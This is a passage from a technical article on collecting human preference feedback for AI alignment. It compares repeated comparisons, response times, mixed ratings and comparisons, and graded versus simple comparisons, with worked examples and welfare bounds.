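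A third answer from each rater breaks the symmetry. In the original population, 14.9% pick $a$ three times and 13.8% reject it three times, and in the reversed population these figures are swapped. The difference would reach two standard errors with about 8,600 raters.

One of Aiyer and Shao's methods gives an output that wins $W$ of $d$ repeated comparisons the score $H_W - H_{d-W}$, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ and $H_0 = 0$. If the rater picks the output with probability $p$, the average score is

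$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

These are the first $d$ terms of the series for $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which in the Bradley-Terry model equals $\beta$ times the difference in utility. More repetitions therefore bring the average score closer to the quantity that matters for welfare.

The NLHF guarantee extends to these scores. If a maximal lottery uses the average scores in place of win rates, the same straight-line argument bounds its loss by the score curve's steepest slope divided by its average slope between utility differences of 0 and 1. At $\beta = 5$ this gives:

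| Comparisons of the same pair by each rater | Loss at most, with many raters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 1.75 |
| 30 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 1.09 |

Aiyer and Shao prove that order $\log(1/\Delta)$ repetitions are necessary and sufficient, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. A variant that randomises the number of repetitions needs only a constant number on average. The obvious method, which estimates each rater's utility difference within its possible range and averages the results, needs order $1/\Delta^2$. Logarithmic growth is slow, but the constants can be large when raters are consistent, as the table shows.

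The proofs also require each repeated answer to be an independent draw, which people are unlikely to provide because someone who remembers their first answer will give it again. Most platforms collect few answers per person anyway. Aiyer and Shao note that 90,000 users cast the 240,000 votes in Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data, fewer than three each, and usually not on the same pair.

### Response times

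How long a person takes to choose may show how strongly they prefer one option, without a second question. In the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, evidence about two options accumulates noisily until it reaches a boundary $b$ on one side or the other. The stronger the preference $v$, measured here as the difference in utility, the faster the evidence drifts. If we ignore response times, the model's choice probabilities are those of Bradley-Terry with $\beta = 2b$.

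The average time to decide is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$. In the minority example, $b$ is 2.5, so the few raters who love $a$ take 2.5 time units on average and the nearly indifferent majority takes 6.2. The comparisons split evenly, but the quicker answers favour $a$ more often.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weight each choice by a function of its response time so that the weighted choices average to the population's mean utility difference, however preferences vary. One anonymous choice per rater is enough if there are many raters. They also estimate the boundary $b$ from the same data. In tests on synthetic data and on real choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, their method matched one that was given the true $b$. The error of a method that used only the choices levelled off above zero.

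Raters comparing two chatbot answers spend most of their time reading, unlike people choosing between two sums of money. A slow reader or a long answer would therefore look like indifference unless the designer separates reading time from deciding time. The main result also assumes that all raters have the same boundary, though some are surely more cautious than others. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

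*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times take almost no effort to record, and *ResponseRank* (2025) already uses them as a proxy for preference strength when fitting reward models. They are therefore worth logging, even if they only help identify which comparisons are close.

### Rating first and comparing afterwards

Ratings are quick to give, but people often place all the best outputs at the top of the scale. Comparisons can still separate those outputs. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) combine ratings and comparisons by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary output of average appeal, whose position they estimate from the data.

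In their simulations, mixing the two kinds of feedback helped when accuracy on the best items counted most and the method used early ratings to decide which items to compare. In a test with 100 items and yes-or-no answers, where each comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 for either kind of feedback alone. A mixture raised it to more than 0.9 at the largest budget. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each kind received at least 10% of the budget. Mixing brought no benefit when every item counted equally and the method chose items to judge at random.

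That budget would allow 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than most AI outputs receive. The data are synthetic, and each item has one true score, so the simulations do not test how well the mixture handles disagreement. The result still suggests a cheap experiment for a company with thumbs-up data. It could spend a tenth of its next labelling budget on comparisons among the most-approved outputs.

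### Why fewer levels can rank better

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about richer feedback in *When Less Is More*. They prove that discarding grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" from comparisons can improve the ranking. Given enough data, counting wins makes far fewer ranking errors than adding up the grades.

The result follows from how the model generates grades. The difference in quality between two items affects which one a rater prefers, but once the direction is fixed, each grade has the same probability for every pair. Raters therefore say "much better" as often about two nearly equal items as about two very different ones. Because the grades don't indicate the size of the difference, including them in the count only adds noise. For closely matched items and the four-grade patterns in the paper's illustrations, a graded count needs about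 22–28% more comparisons to be as accurate as a simple count. With eight grades and the least favourable pattern, it needs 2.5 times as many.

In the welfare bounds, a level in a threshold ballot limits the rater's utility to a range by definition, and raters may truly want different things. Xu and colleagues instead assume a single true ranking that everyone perceives with noise, and they aim to recover that ranking however close two items are.

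They also tested the idea on MovieLens film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they took 70% of the users who had rated the two differently, decided which film was better by counting either preferences or stars, and used the result to predict the preferences of the other 30%. Counting preferences gave more accurate predictions, and the difference was highly statistically significant.

That test rewards agreement with the majority. Suppose 60 people rate film X one star above film Y, and 40 rate Y three stars above X. Counting how many people prefer each film selects X, which correctly predicts the preference of 60% of similar users. Adding up the stars selects Y, which is correct for only 40% of them but has 60 more stars in total. If stars measure utility, Y is the better choice for the group, even though it predicts preferences less accurately.

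### Noise and inconsistent scales

Random error alone is a weak argument against finer ratings. Suppose utilities on a 0-to-1 scale average 0.5 and vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each rater reports a number with random error that also has a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance per report is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A yes-or-no answer at a separate random threshold for each rater has a variance of 0.25, so this method needs about three times as many raters to estimate average utility as precisely. The numerical report remains more informative until the standard deviation of its error exceeds about 0.46, nearly half the scale.

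Errors that do not average out are a bigger problem. If one rater uses the full range from one to five stars and another gives only threes and fours, the first has up to four times as much influence on the totals, though they may not care more about the result. Rescaling each person's ratings corrects this but has the same drawback as standardising the payments.

Finer levels can also magnify the effect of a few mistakes. With 100 outputs, the four geometric thresholds for a deterministic rule run from 0.005 to 0.266, so one mistaken top rating counts as much as 53 ratings in the lowest approved level. Suppose 99 outputs are worth about 0.01 to everyone and one is worthless but looks impressive. The 99 each receive a virtual utility of 0.005 per rater. If 2% of raters mistakenly put the impressive one in the top level and the rest put it at the bottom, it receives 0.02 × 0.266 = 0.0053 per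 rater and wins. With the single threshold of 0.005, it would lose, with 2% approval against 100% for the others.

A designer can test whether raters' grades reflect strength of preference by repeating some comparisons after a few weeks. If they do, people who first answered "much better" should choose the same output again more often than those who answered "slightly better". In Xu and colleagues' model, both groups would repeat their choice equally often, and the designer could drop the grades without losing anything.
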